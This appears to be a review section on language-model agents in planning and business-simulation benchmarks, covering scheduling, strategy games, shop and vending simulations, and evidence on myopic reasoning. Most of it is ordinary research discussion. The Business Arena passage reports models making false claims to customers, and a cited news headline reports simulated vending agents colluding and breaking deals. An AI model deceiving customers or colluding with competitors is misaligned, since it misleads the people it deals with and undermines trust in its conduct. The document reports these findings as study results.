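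The hardest test so far used problems that nobody had solved. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) used Claude models released between June and September 2026 as coding agents. One problem was to schedule 100 jobs on 1,000 machines, with 100,000 operations in total, so that the last job finishes as early as possible. An agent-written program produced a schedule of 525,515 time units, compared with 533,080 for the best earlier schedule. No schedule can be shorter than 522,298, so the new one is at most 0.6% longer than the optimum.

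Without any changes, the same program improved the best known schedules for all ten problems in that family and reached the proven optimum on two. Albrecht and colleagues also gave it and two commercial solvers equal time on the same computer. Its schedules were 0.0–1.8% above the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.6–5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for Hexaly. In some of the study's runs, the researchers supplied goals, feedback and research papers, but they wrote none of the solver code. CP Optimizer did better than the agents, however, on one set of factory problems with transport robots.

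Agents that can write code don't always use it to search for the optimum. In *OR-License* (2026), a test of practical operations research from October, agents used a general-purpose solver in 78.0% of tasks, while a human expert used one in 93.5%. The agents built solutions with greedy or other simple rules in 29.6% of tasks, compared with 19.4% for the expert. These figures don't measure how good the solutions were, and one solution can combine both approaches. But in a task structured like the van example, an agent that uses only a greedy rule can still end up with the plan that costs 160.

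## Do models favour short-term gains over long-term investment?

In the van problem, every cost is due at once. Many business decisions, like the two investments in the four-period firm, involve spending money now for a return years later. The best-known evidence that language models neglect such investments is *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), published in *Strategy Science* in March. In a business-school game, several of the strongest models of 2025 spent most of their research money on an old product and neglected its successor.

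### A battery firm with an ageing product

In the game, Back Bay Battery, the player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start. Supercapacitors, a newer technology that doesn't yet meet most customers' needs, bring in the rest. Each year the player sets 14 numbers: a price and a sales forecast for each product, and the research spending on five features of each.

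The old product is profitable, but its sales fall around the fourth year because of cheap foreign competition. The player can soften the fall by cutting costs and prices but can't prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of research before demand picks up, and a single experimental investment almost never pays off. But once the technology passes a threshold, its sales can grow very fast. The research budget is at most 3% of forecast revenue, which is too little to fund every project. A player can therefore also fail by spreading the money too thinly, or by betting on supercapacitors so early that the old business can't pay for them.

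In the standard mode, dismissal ends the game early. It happens if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the firm loses money three years in a row.

Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models. In each year of the game, their program sent the model the same figures and market news that a human player sees. Teaching notes for the game are available online, so a model might remember how to win. To prevent this, they rewrote the briefing and replaced every name that could identify the game, turning supercapacitors into "quantum storage cells" and the firm into "EnergyCo". They also asked six models how to win the game. Four gave detailed advice when given its real name, but none gave useful advice about "EnergyCo". The new name alone therefore did not help these models recall how to win, although a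 model that sees the whole game could still recognize a familiar kind of business lesson. Allen and McDonald wanted models to be able to use such general knowledge.

For context, they collected the first attempts of 249 MBA students from five years between 2018 and 2025.

### High profit and a neglected successor

Allen and McDonald recorded three outcomes:

- total profit over the eight years
- total revenue, leaving out the new product's revenue in the final year
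- the new product's revenue in the final year

They rescaled each outcome so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three into a composite score.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all above the student average. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it. The last three earned relatively high profits but had very low revenue, especially from the new product. Their written explanations fit these results. GPT-5, for example, decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the disguised name for supercapacitors). Early dismissals explain some of the low revenue, but revenue was also low in the years before the models were dismissed.

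Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in the newest models, caused partly by a bias toward the core business. The release dates only loosely support that description. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 ranked below the students. Claude Sonnet 4, which came third, is a month newer than o3. The open models scored much lower than the proprietary ones and showed no clear decline.

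### An easier mode and a clearer goal

In the game's basic mode, the player can't be fired. GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from the new product, so being fired early doesn't explain why they neglected it.

But GPT-5.2, from December 2025, replaced o3-mini at the top of the ranking, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than before. Allen and McDonald found that o3-mini had often done well in the standard mode because its cautious pricing kept it from losing the job. In many runs it finished with about $50 million in supercapacitor revenue despite investing very little in supercapacitors. So the winner of the main test did not invest much for the long term either, and a high composite score is weak evidence of long-term planning. GPT-5.2's first place also shows that not all of the latest models at the end of 2025 scored low in this game.

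The original prompt only asked for the year's decisions. Allen and McDonald also tried a prompt that told the models to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still scored below what lighter models had achieved with the original prompt. Models such as o3-mini got much worse. They put so much into the new product that the firm lost money, and they lost the job much earlier. The average score fell sharply, but newer models now tended to score higher than older ones.

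Allen and McDonald suggest that the frontier models follow instructions rigidly, while the earlier ones are flexible until they receive a narrow goal. It is at least as plausible that the frontier models were better at pursuing two aims at once. The new prompt had two parts, and the earlier models ignored the second, which was to keep the existing markets profitable.

### Was neglecting the new product a mistake?

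The original prompt did not specify what the models should maximize. Total profit over eight years is an ordinary goal for a manager, and it weights profit equally in every year. Allen and McDonald call concentrating on the old product "one viable route to high performance", because it can produce strong total profits. It usually leaves the firm weaker at the end than at the start, but that matters only to an owner who cares what the firm is worth after year eight. A model that aimed for total profit and earned a lot of it was not necessarily short-sighted.

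The ranking also depends on the weight given to each outcome. Suppose one run scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new product, while another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second run scores higher, at 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for half and the other outcomes for a quarter each, both runs score 0.55, and any greater weight on profit puts the first run ahead. Equal weights also favour growth more than they seem to, because two of the three outcomes largely reward the same thing. Among the models, final revenue from the new product had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit.

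The comparison with students also has problems. Their course covered the conflict between exploiting an old business and exploring a new one, so they had good reason to expect the new product to matter. They also played unsupervised at home. Allen and McDonald call the comparison imperfect and don't rely on it as their main result.

They also don't report an optimum. The simulation contains no randomness, so a program could search for the plan with the highest profit, or the highest value of any other goal. Without such a search, nobody can tell how far GPT-5 fell short of the optimum, or whether its strategy was a local optimum. The composite score can't be used to tell either, because it is scaled to the best and worst runs in the sample.

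Without a stated goal, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the old product first, and GPT-5 and o3 did so in both modes. This does not show a general bias toward short-term gains, but an owner who wants growth and gives vague instructions could easily get the wrong strategy from these models. The unstated goal may not fully explain their choice, since asking for growth helped them only a little. That evidence is also weak, however, because the composite score still rewarded profit and could hide a shift toward the new product.

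### Reasonable turns and a poor investment path

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, June 2026) reported a similar pattern in a trading game. Players negotiate trades, turn some resources into others, and bid for colonies and technologies that increase later production. Only what a player holds at the end counts, so a good player invests early, lets production build up and turns it into points late.

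Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves resources, keeps its stocks balanced and makes no obvious blunder on any turn. But it doesn't buy productive assets early, so it has little to turn into points at the end. If better play was available, some of these turns must have been mistakes, because the optimality gap is the sum of the losses from each decision. These mistakes look defensible only when each turn is judged by its immediate result.

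Feng and colleagues don't report how often this happens, how well people would do or what the best strategy would earn. The harness may also contribute to the problem, because it asks the model for a new long-term plan every turn and then handles trading, production and bidding in separate prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest when all the players in a game used the same model.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents sometimes overpaid for ships, the currency used in the auctions. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, gave up goods with a listed value of 3 for a single ship with a listed value of 1. Feng and colleagues count this as a valuation error, and it often may be, but it could instead reflect long-term planning. Ships buy long-term assets, so a player who plans to invest could have a good reason to pay more than the listed value.

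### Lending firms that ran out of cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in March 2026 as the finance chief of a simulated lending company. The company starts with $15 million and runs for 132 months. Each month the agent can take one action: close the books to get an accurate picture of the firm's finances, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Requests for money can fail, and successful ones take one to six months to pay out. If cash drops below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

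| Player | Runs survived | Average score ($ million) | Money raised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 207.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 92.4 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 16.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Four other models also failed in every run. Han and colleagues give an overall survival rate of 16%, which matches 8 survivals in 50 runs by the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average for all 11 models is about 19%. The ranking is rough because each model had so few runs, but a small Qwen model did far better than one about 44 times its size.

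The human baseline scored nearly twice as high as the best model, but it comes from only two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. The two experts who checked the simulator's accounts had the same amounts of experience, so they were probably the same people and may have understood the simulator unusually well. The two players also seem to have used different strategies, since the average and spread of their borrowing are consistent with one borrowing about $152 million and the other borrowing nothing.

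The human players scored nearly twice as high as the model, but the score exaggerates the difference in the value of the businesses they built. It is five times the last year's revenue plus the remaining cash, minus a small charge for using tools. It doesn't subtract outstanding debt or account for how selling new shares reduces existing owners' stake in the firm. About $137 million of the human players' $152 million score was cash, much of it presumably from investors or lenders.

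Bankruptcy is a failure under any scoring rule, but pursuing quick profit doesn't seem to have caused it. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy worsened. The human players had built a large reserve in the first 20 months, while most models had not. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99.1% of its months. In one run, it correctly recognised at the start that new loans were draining the firm's cash, then dismissed the danger after a single forecast. In month 58, it cited a balance of $6.3 million when the firm had $0.55 million left, and it ran out of cash a month later. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books. It requested emergency funding when it had $261,000 left, although the money could take six months to arrive.

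Raising a reserve is like the investments in the four-period firm, because a manager has to act well before the benefit appears. These models missed that benefit mainly because they failed to act and relied on out-of-date information.

### Caution and patience

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, asked five small or older models to move money among a firm's business units, using conflicting advice from four executives. Each model attempted each of 13 scenarios once. The most common fault was moving too little money, which the scoring program found in 21 of the 65 attempts. But the program penalizes moving too little more heavily than moving too much. It also scores the plan directly, without simulating what the money later earns, so the results provide little evidence about whether models undervalue distant returns.

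In one scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured a high-growth unit over the core business. The growth unit had lost 35% of its potential market, while an older unit had stabilized. The model moved only 3% of the firm's resources, on the grounds that the growth unit still had long-term potential. Dai and colleagues gave this plan 35 out of 100, their lowest score for that scenario.

Models also don't appear impatient when researchers ask them directly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate, k, in the formula

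value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

The discount rate was 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini and 0.013 for ordinary people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today to the models and about $72 to the people. If a model ran a firm the way it answered this questionnaire, impatience would not stop it from investing.

A low discount rate on one questionnaire is poor evidence that a model has a stable preference for the long term. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models made choices between sooner and later rewards that didn't fit any consistent discount rate. For example, a larger reward for waiting didn't reliably make a model more likely to wait.

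### Newer models with a stated goal

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of an unstated goal by scoring agents on the cash they have left after running a software startup for 500 simulated days. They start with $1 million and no customers. Research takes days to weeks, and poor service may drive customers away only much later. In mid-2026, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, even counting each model's best run. A program with fixed rules did better than every model tested.

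The models fell short in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting spending and saving cash early, which looks most like GPT-5's caution in the battery game. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many options early and won more customers than Fable 5, but it became passive after building up some cash and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 kept fewer customers and continued adjusting its strategy until late in the run. A startup has no established product to protect, so this test can show excessive caution but not a bias toward the core business.

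The most useful recent evidence comes from *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026), in which eight firms competed in one market for 500 days. Each firm started with $500,000, and its larger research projects typically took 45 to 150 days. The score was the change in the firm's value, counting only cash and stock at the end. Each model ran a firm 24 times.

| Manager | Average score ($ thousand) | Went bankrupt |
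|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | −47.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 37.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made money in different ways. Astra repeatedly cut stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and then scaled down as demand weakened. Yan and colleagues suggest that the successful models matched their continuing costs to actual demand.

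The other firms may have done poorly for reasons other than too little investment. When Astra replaced the fixed-rules manager, its rivals' spending fell by more than their revenue on average, so some of them may have been spending too much. Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on product development when Sol was in the market, and Doubao followed a rival's prices and sometimes offered further discounts. Yan and colleagues treat these patterns as possible explanations and haven't tested them separately.

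The fixed rules aren't optimal, so beating them doesn't show that Astra or Sol played close to the best strategy. The score is also based on final cash and stock, so it excludes the value of research that would pay off after day 500. But in this test, where long projects were available and the scoring was clear, the best models of late 2026 did not need to give up profit for a long-term plan or underfund the firm to protect its cash.

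## Do models manage some parts of a task well and neglect others?

In Allen and McDonald's battery game, some models neglected a new product, which was a long-term investment but also just one part of the business. A manager can also neglect work that has immediate benefits, such as answering customers. Testing whether models do this requires a task with many kinds of decision and a separate score for each. In August, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Business Arena*. It simulates a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries.

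### One shop with many jobs

The agent starts with $80,000 and runs the shop for 30 simulated days, which represent a calendar year. It chooses from 965 supplier offers for 135 products, picks countries to sell in, applies for permits, sets prices, buys advertising, answers customers and manages cash. It has more than 60 tools and can write its own programs. It can't see demand directly but can estimate it from search trends, holiday calendars and its own sales. Sixty scripted sellers compete with it. The score is the shop's final net worth, with unsold stock valued at 85% of its cost.

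Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each. Their mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall, 51% of runs lost money, and only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run.

The best strategy that Pan and colleagues designed finished with $436,195, or 2.3 times the best model's mean. This fixed program uses only information available to the agents. For each combination of product and destination, it estimates demand and profit after shipping, tariffs and other costs. It starts from public market signals and revises its estimates as sales come in.

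A single spending plan then controls the other decisions by setting how much cash to hold back, how many products to carry and how much to risk on each. The program first buys small amounts of many products, then puts more money into those that sell, and near the end turns stock back into cash. It sells in a country only once it has the permits, and advertises only products that are in stock and profitable. The program carried 52 products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro carried 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 8.

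This is the best known strategy, but it has not been proven optimal. The people who wrote it also built the market, which gave them an advantage over a model encountering it for the first time. Pan and colleagues list results for six expert strategies, and only two beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's average.

### Similar totals, different profiles

Pan and colleagues also scored each model on each part of the business. The table shows two pairs of models with similar totals.

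| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final net worth | $168,867 | $164,204 | $93,946 | $93,066 |
| Capital put to work, as a share of starting capital | 167% | 150% | 79% | 84% |
| Stock sold | 94% | 76% | 72% | 95% |
| Margin on orders | 39% | 49% | 33% | 35% |
| Return on advertising, as a multiple of spending | 9.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Answered inquiries that led to a sale | 64% | 81% | 84% | 61% |
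| Replies without false claims | 98% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Average fines | under $100 | $0 | $6,200 | $6,200 |

The two Opus models finished less than $1,000 apart, but Opus 4.6 sold almost all its stock, while Opus 4.8 was much better with customers. Pan and colleagues call Opus 4.8 a customer-service specialist and describe Sol and Opus 4.6 as volume wholesalers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they call a "premium house", had a 52% margin and sold 66% of its stock.

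These labels mix differences that reflect a trade-off with differences that don't. A shop that raises its prices sells less, so a low score for stock sold can result from a high margin, and even a perfect manager has to choose between the two. The best expert strategy sold only 61% of its stock, at a 73% margin, so Sol may have sold 94% because it priced too low. Customer service involves no such trade-off, since Opus 4.6 gained nothing from making false claims in 38% of its replies.

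The components also differ greatly in value. Pan and colleagues compared scripted shops that differed in only one respect. Shops whose prices covered every cost earned $50,300 more than shops with a fixed high markup, but shops that gave customers well-informed replies earned only $5,600 more than shops that gave generic ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore lost little by turning just 57% of the inquiries it answered into sales.

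### Permits and fines

Neglecting permits cost the models the most money. The fine for selling without one is at least $500 for the first violation and at least $2,500 by the fifth. Six of the 15 models lost money on average, and their fines equaled 62% to 101% of their average losses. Obeying the rules would have saved somewhat less than this, because permits cost money and a shop misses sales while it waits for one. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and all the expert strategies paid no fines.

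Some of this neglect occurs even when the model knows what it has to do. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning and reasoned that it had to fix the missing permit, but it never used the tools for checking permits or applying for them. It finished with 34 violations and $80,000 in fines. This looks like the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit problems, and here the right action needed no calculation.

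Pan and colleagues also use the record of each transaction to trace gains and losses to single actions. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out the full cost of sending a product to Brazil and earned a 31.5% margin on it, but it underestimated the delivery cost of another product and lost 37% on the order. An average pricing score would hide both results. This method calculates the value of only the action taken, so it doesn't measure per-decision loss.

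Pan and colleagues can save the whole state of a run and restart from it, which let them run several copies of Qwen 3.8 Max Preview side by side and continue only from the two richest. Selecting every five days led to a final net worth of $108,878, compared with $93,111 when they selected every day, which was about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck may have played a part. But a day is plausibly too short to judge a decision, since stock takes longer than that to arrive and sell.

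### Good bargaining and poor results

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness in a different market. They work for Alibaba's Qwen team and tested 18 models, including Qwen models. In each of five runs, a model started with ¥100,000 and ran up to four online stores for a simulated year. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining. On a scale where 0 is the public reference price and 1 is the supplier's cost, it scored 0.81, while accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. It also sent only 0.12% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, the lowest share of any model. Yet it finished eighth, with ¥259,000. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with ¥1,431,000, although 18% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers. Losses from fraud were smaller than the amount spent with these suppliers, because many of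 them delivered most of the goods or merely overcharged.

Nearly all the models neglected parts of the task. Changes to retail prices made up 0.66% of all tool calls, and nine of the 18 models made fewer than three such calls a year on average, although demand varied with the seasons and promotions. One call can change many prices, though, and nobody tested whether more frequent changes would have earned more. Models also didn't learn to buy more cheaply. When they reordered an item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 paid more than if the prices they had already obtained had come in random order.

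Newer models also handle some parts of a task better than others. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran a coffee-roasting firm for 90 days in a market with five other AI-run firms. In the November 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned $5,577.

Sonnet and Astra, the two leaders, made their money differently. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% below the asking price, compared with 2–9% for the other models, and paid about $4 per kilogram while they paid $5 to $7. Astra bargained less hard but took in more revenue, $45,778 compared with Sonnet's $35,560. Opus 5.5 also took in slightly more revenue than Sonnet, but its margin was only 24%, compared with Sonnet's 52%. Even Sonnet earned only about half of what Sugiura and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions,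 that a roaster could earn. Its hard bargaining also depended on farmers having only two roasters to sell to.

### Work that stops during the year

An average over a whole run can hide changes in behaviour. In July, Shi, Tao and colleagues (*MerchantBench*, 2026) looked for such changes using an online shop that can list up to 50 products, holds no stock, and orders each item from a supplier when a customer buys it. The agent can act twice a day for 365 days. Eight models each ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses.

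Three people with no online selling experience finished with an average of RMB 217,610. The best combination of model and harness averaged RMB 59,460, or 27% as much.

Many agents gradually did less. In the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max acted at 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Checks on suppliers rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, so it was mostly reacting to problems and rarely looking for new products. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop could not recover, then took no action at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities.

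Other agents stayed with a mistaken policy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three because it concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in this shop has its own demand, so the removals only lost sales. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max got the closing date wrong and stopped filling empty places in the shop 83 days too early. The human players moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, while three of the models kept to roughly the same price range all year.

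The models had found and listed products earlier in the same runs, so these failures don't show that they were unable to do so. Inactivity doesn't fully explain the failures either. In the simpler harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, nearly as many as the human average of 8,311, but finished with less than a fifth as much money as the humans.

### Vending machines and a real shop

This kind of test began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents run a simulated vending machine. Ordering, stocking, pricing and paying fees are each simple, but an agent has to keep doing all of them over a very long period. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left after a year. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and even the top models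 earn only a small fraction of that.

In an August 2026 test with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competitors take each other's customers, so this balance can't be compared directly with the $63,000.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how they gave the model a notes tool, web search and a way to talk to customers, and told it to make a profit. By Anthropic's account, the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it sold some goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

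Futurism reported that a similar kiosk in a newspaper's office went bankrupt after its agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. These real shops show that the problem also occurs outside simulations, but each is a single run with its own customers, so they can't establish which parts of a task a model typically manages well or neglects.

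### A threat noticed too late

A single anecdote from the strategy game Civilization VI suggests that an agent may also neglect part of a task because it doesn't notice a threat. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post from June, describes an agent that dominated trade, had allies on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns before the agent recognized the threat. With no peaceful way left to stop it, the agent levelled Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, but not by the cultural victory the agent had been trying to prevent.

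The author blames what he calls the sensorium effect. A human player sees the whole map, but this agent learned only what it asked for through its 76 tools. Its standard summary listed its own money, science and cities, but nothing about its rivals. The harness may therefore have contributed as much as poor judgement. But in another game, the agent built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, even though it had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

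### Is it really specialization?

Luck, the harness or a sensible choice by the model could also explain why it manages some parts of a task well and neglects others. The four studies differ in how well they can test these explanations.

| Study | Runs per model in each set-up | Harnesses | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Fan and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 |
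| Sugiura and colleagues | 3 | 2 | Several roles and two sets of rivals |

Pan and colleagues have the best evidence that the results are not due to chance. They estimate the reliability of a model's total score at 0.63 for one run and 0.94 for the average of ten, where 1 would mean no random variation. They don't report reliability for the component scores, but a difference as large as that between 95% and 72% of stock sold is unlikely to be due to chance over ten runs.

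Some other scores are much less certain. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the standard deviation of the share of spending lost to fraudulent suppliers was larger than the mean for 15 of the 18 models. The share of approaches to fraudulent suppliers that led to an order is better evidence of a real difference. It was 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sugiura and colleagues had models run a farm instead of a roaster, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but its lead over Sonnet 5.5 was only about $200, and results varied by more than $800 between runs.

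Leaving a component weak makes sense if improving it would lose more than it gains. Sol's product returns in E-Commerce Bench may be an example. Its high prices added 4.5 percentage points to the share of goods that customers sent back, and it paid ¥1.62 million in refunds, more than any other model, but it still earned the most. Only a substitution test could show whether lower prices would have earned it more, and none of the four studies reports one for a model's components. Failing to get permits is hard to defend in this way, because fines made up most of the weaker shops' losses.

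The harness can change the results a great deal. Shi and colleagues compared a minimal harness with one that adds code execution, planning and memory. Qwen3.7-Max ranked sixth of eight models with the minimal harness (RMB 20,660) and first with the richer one (RMB 59,460). Its three runs with the richer harness varied widely, but seven of the eight models earned more with that harness. In CoffeeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $5,577 with one harness and $12,194 with the other, again with large variation, although the overall ranking of the models stayed much the same.

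Models' rankings differ considerably between similar markets, which suggests that their strengths are not fixed. Thirteen models appear in both Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench, and the correlation between their two rankings is only about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of five runs. In Business Arena, it had written a program that calculated the full cost of each route and adjusted prices to protect its margin. It could not do this in E-Commerce Bench, which offered 18 shop tools and no way to run code. If that program produced its high margins, the "premium house" came from both the model and the harness.

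## Why would a capable model settle for a locally good strategy?

Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the most profitable shop in one simulated market and went bankrupt twice in a similar one, so a poor result doesn't prove that a model can't do better. A capable model might settle for a locally good strategy because it chooses each step by how good that step looks, because it loses track of the situation, because of habits from its training, or because it pursues a goal other than the one it is scored on. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the task.

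### Choosing by how good the next step looks

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. In this account, a model scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score, although the score need not reflect what the action makes possible later.

Suppose an agent looks for an answer by following links. Link A looks relevant and scores 0.9, while link B scores 0.2. A leads to a dead end, and B leads to a page with the answer, which is worth 100 points. The agent follows A and gets nothing. Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about agents of this kind:

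- The loss can be as large as one likes. The answer behind link B could be worth a million points, and the agent would still follow A.
- Keeping more candidates doesn't remove the problem. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial paths. If that number is two, the agent keeps both A and B, but one more attractive dead end would push B out.
- In some environments, looking one step past each link is enough to get the best possible return, while greedy choice gets nothing.

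These are worst cases, because the proofs fix the score first and then build an environment in which it misleads. A score such as Q\*, which includes the value of later steps, would not mislead. Wang and colleagues prove a worst case for short lookahead too. An agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can lose at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋, where R is the largest single-step reward and the brackets mean rounding down. In the four-period firm, a manager who counts only earnings from this period and the next still always harvests, because two harvests bring 20 and two investments bring nothing. A manager who also counts a third period finds the better plan, which earns 40 by then instead of 30.

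The propositions hold for any agent that sees only a local score. They apply to a language model only if its reasoning doesn't look ahead.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem using knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. An agent answers a question by moving from item to item along labelled links. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also identified *myopic traps*, first moves that have one of the highest local scores but leave the answer much farther away or impossible to reach.

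| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search, eight paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead, two steps | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |

All three strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all three failed when the researchers forced a trap. The first decision therefore seems to cause most of the difference between the strategies. But some traps cut off every route to the answer, which makes failure certain. Many of the routes are also only one to four links long, so the first link is a large part of the task. Beam search fell into traps more often than greedy choice but still answered more questions on all three question sets, so traps can't account for all the errors.

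A more basic problem is that the "reasoning" strategy in this experiment is greedy by design, because the agent has to take the action with the best immediate score. The experiment therefore measures how much greedy choice hurts performance, not whether a model chooses greedily when it can reason freely. In a separate test on household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning that could think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time. A prompted agent without that training succeeded 61.3% of the time, and one using FLARE, the planning method that Wang and colleagues propose, succeeded 77.8% of the time.

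### Does written reasoning look ahead?

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, the four-in-a-row study, has more direct evidence. The researchers compared two rules for predicting a model's moves. The minimax rule works backwards from the last future positions in the model's written reasoning, using every position along the way. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted better for every model. When the two disagreed, only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the minimax rule was right on 512. The models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people.

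The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. When only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences were restored, the choice changed on just 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. This suggests that the models write out long lookahead but don't use it to choose a move. However, the restored paragraphs may contain a judgment that the model reached by looking further ahead, and restoring that judgment would restore the choice even if it depended on the lookahead. The study also had to leave out models whose makers show only summaries of their reasoning, including GPT-5.

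Models do little planning before they write. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model forms an internal representation of "accountant" that makes it write "an" instead of "a", and suppressing that representation makes "an" less likely. Smaller models often chose the wrong article, and even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when they wrote rhyming couplets. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. When the task was to decide whether a digit appears an even number of times, their predictions were no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. Neither result rules out planning in the written reasoning.

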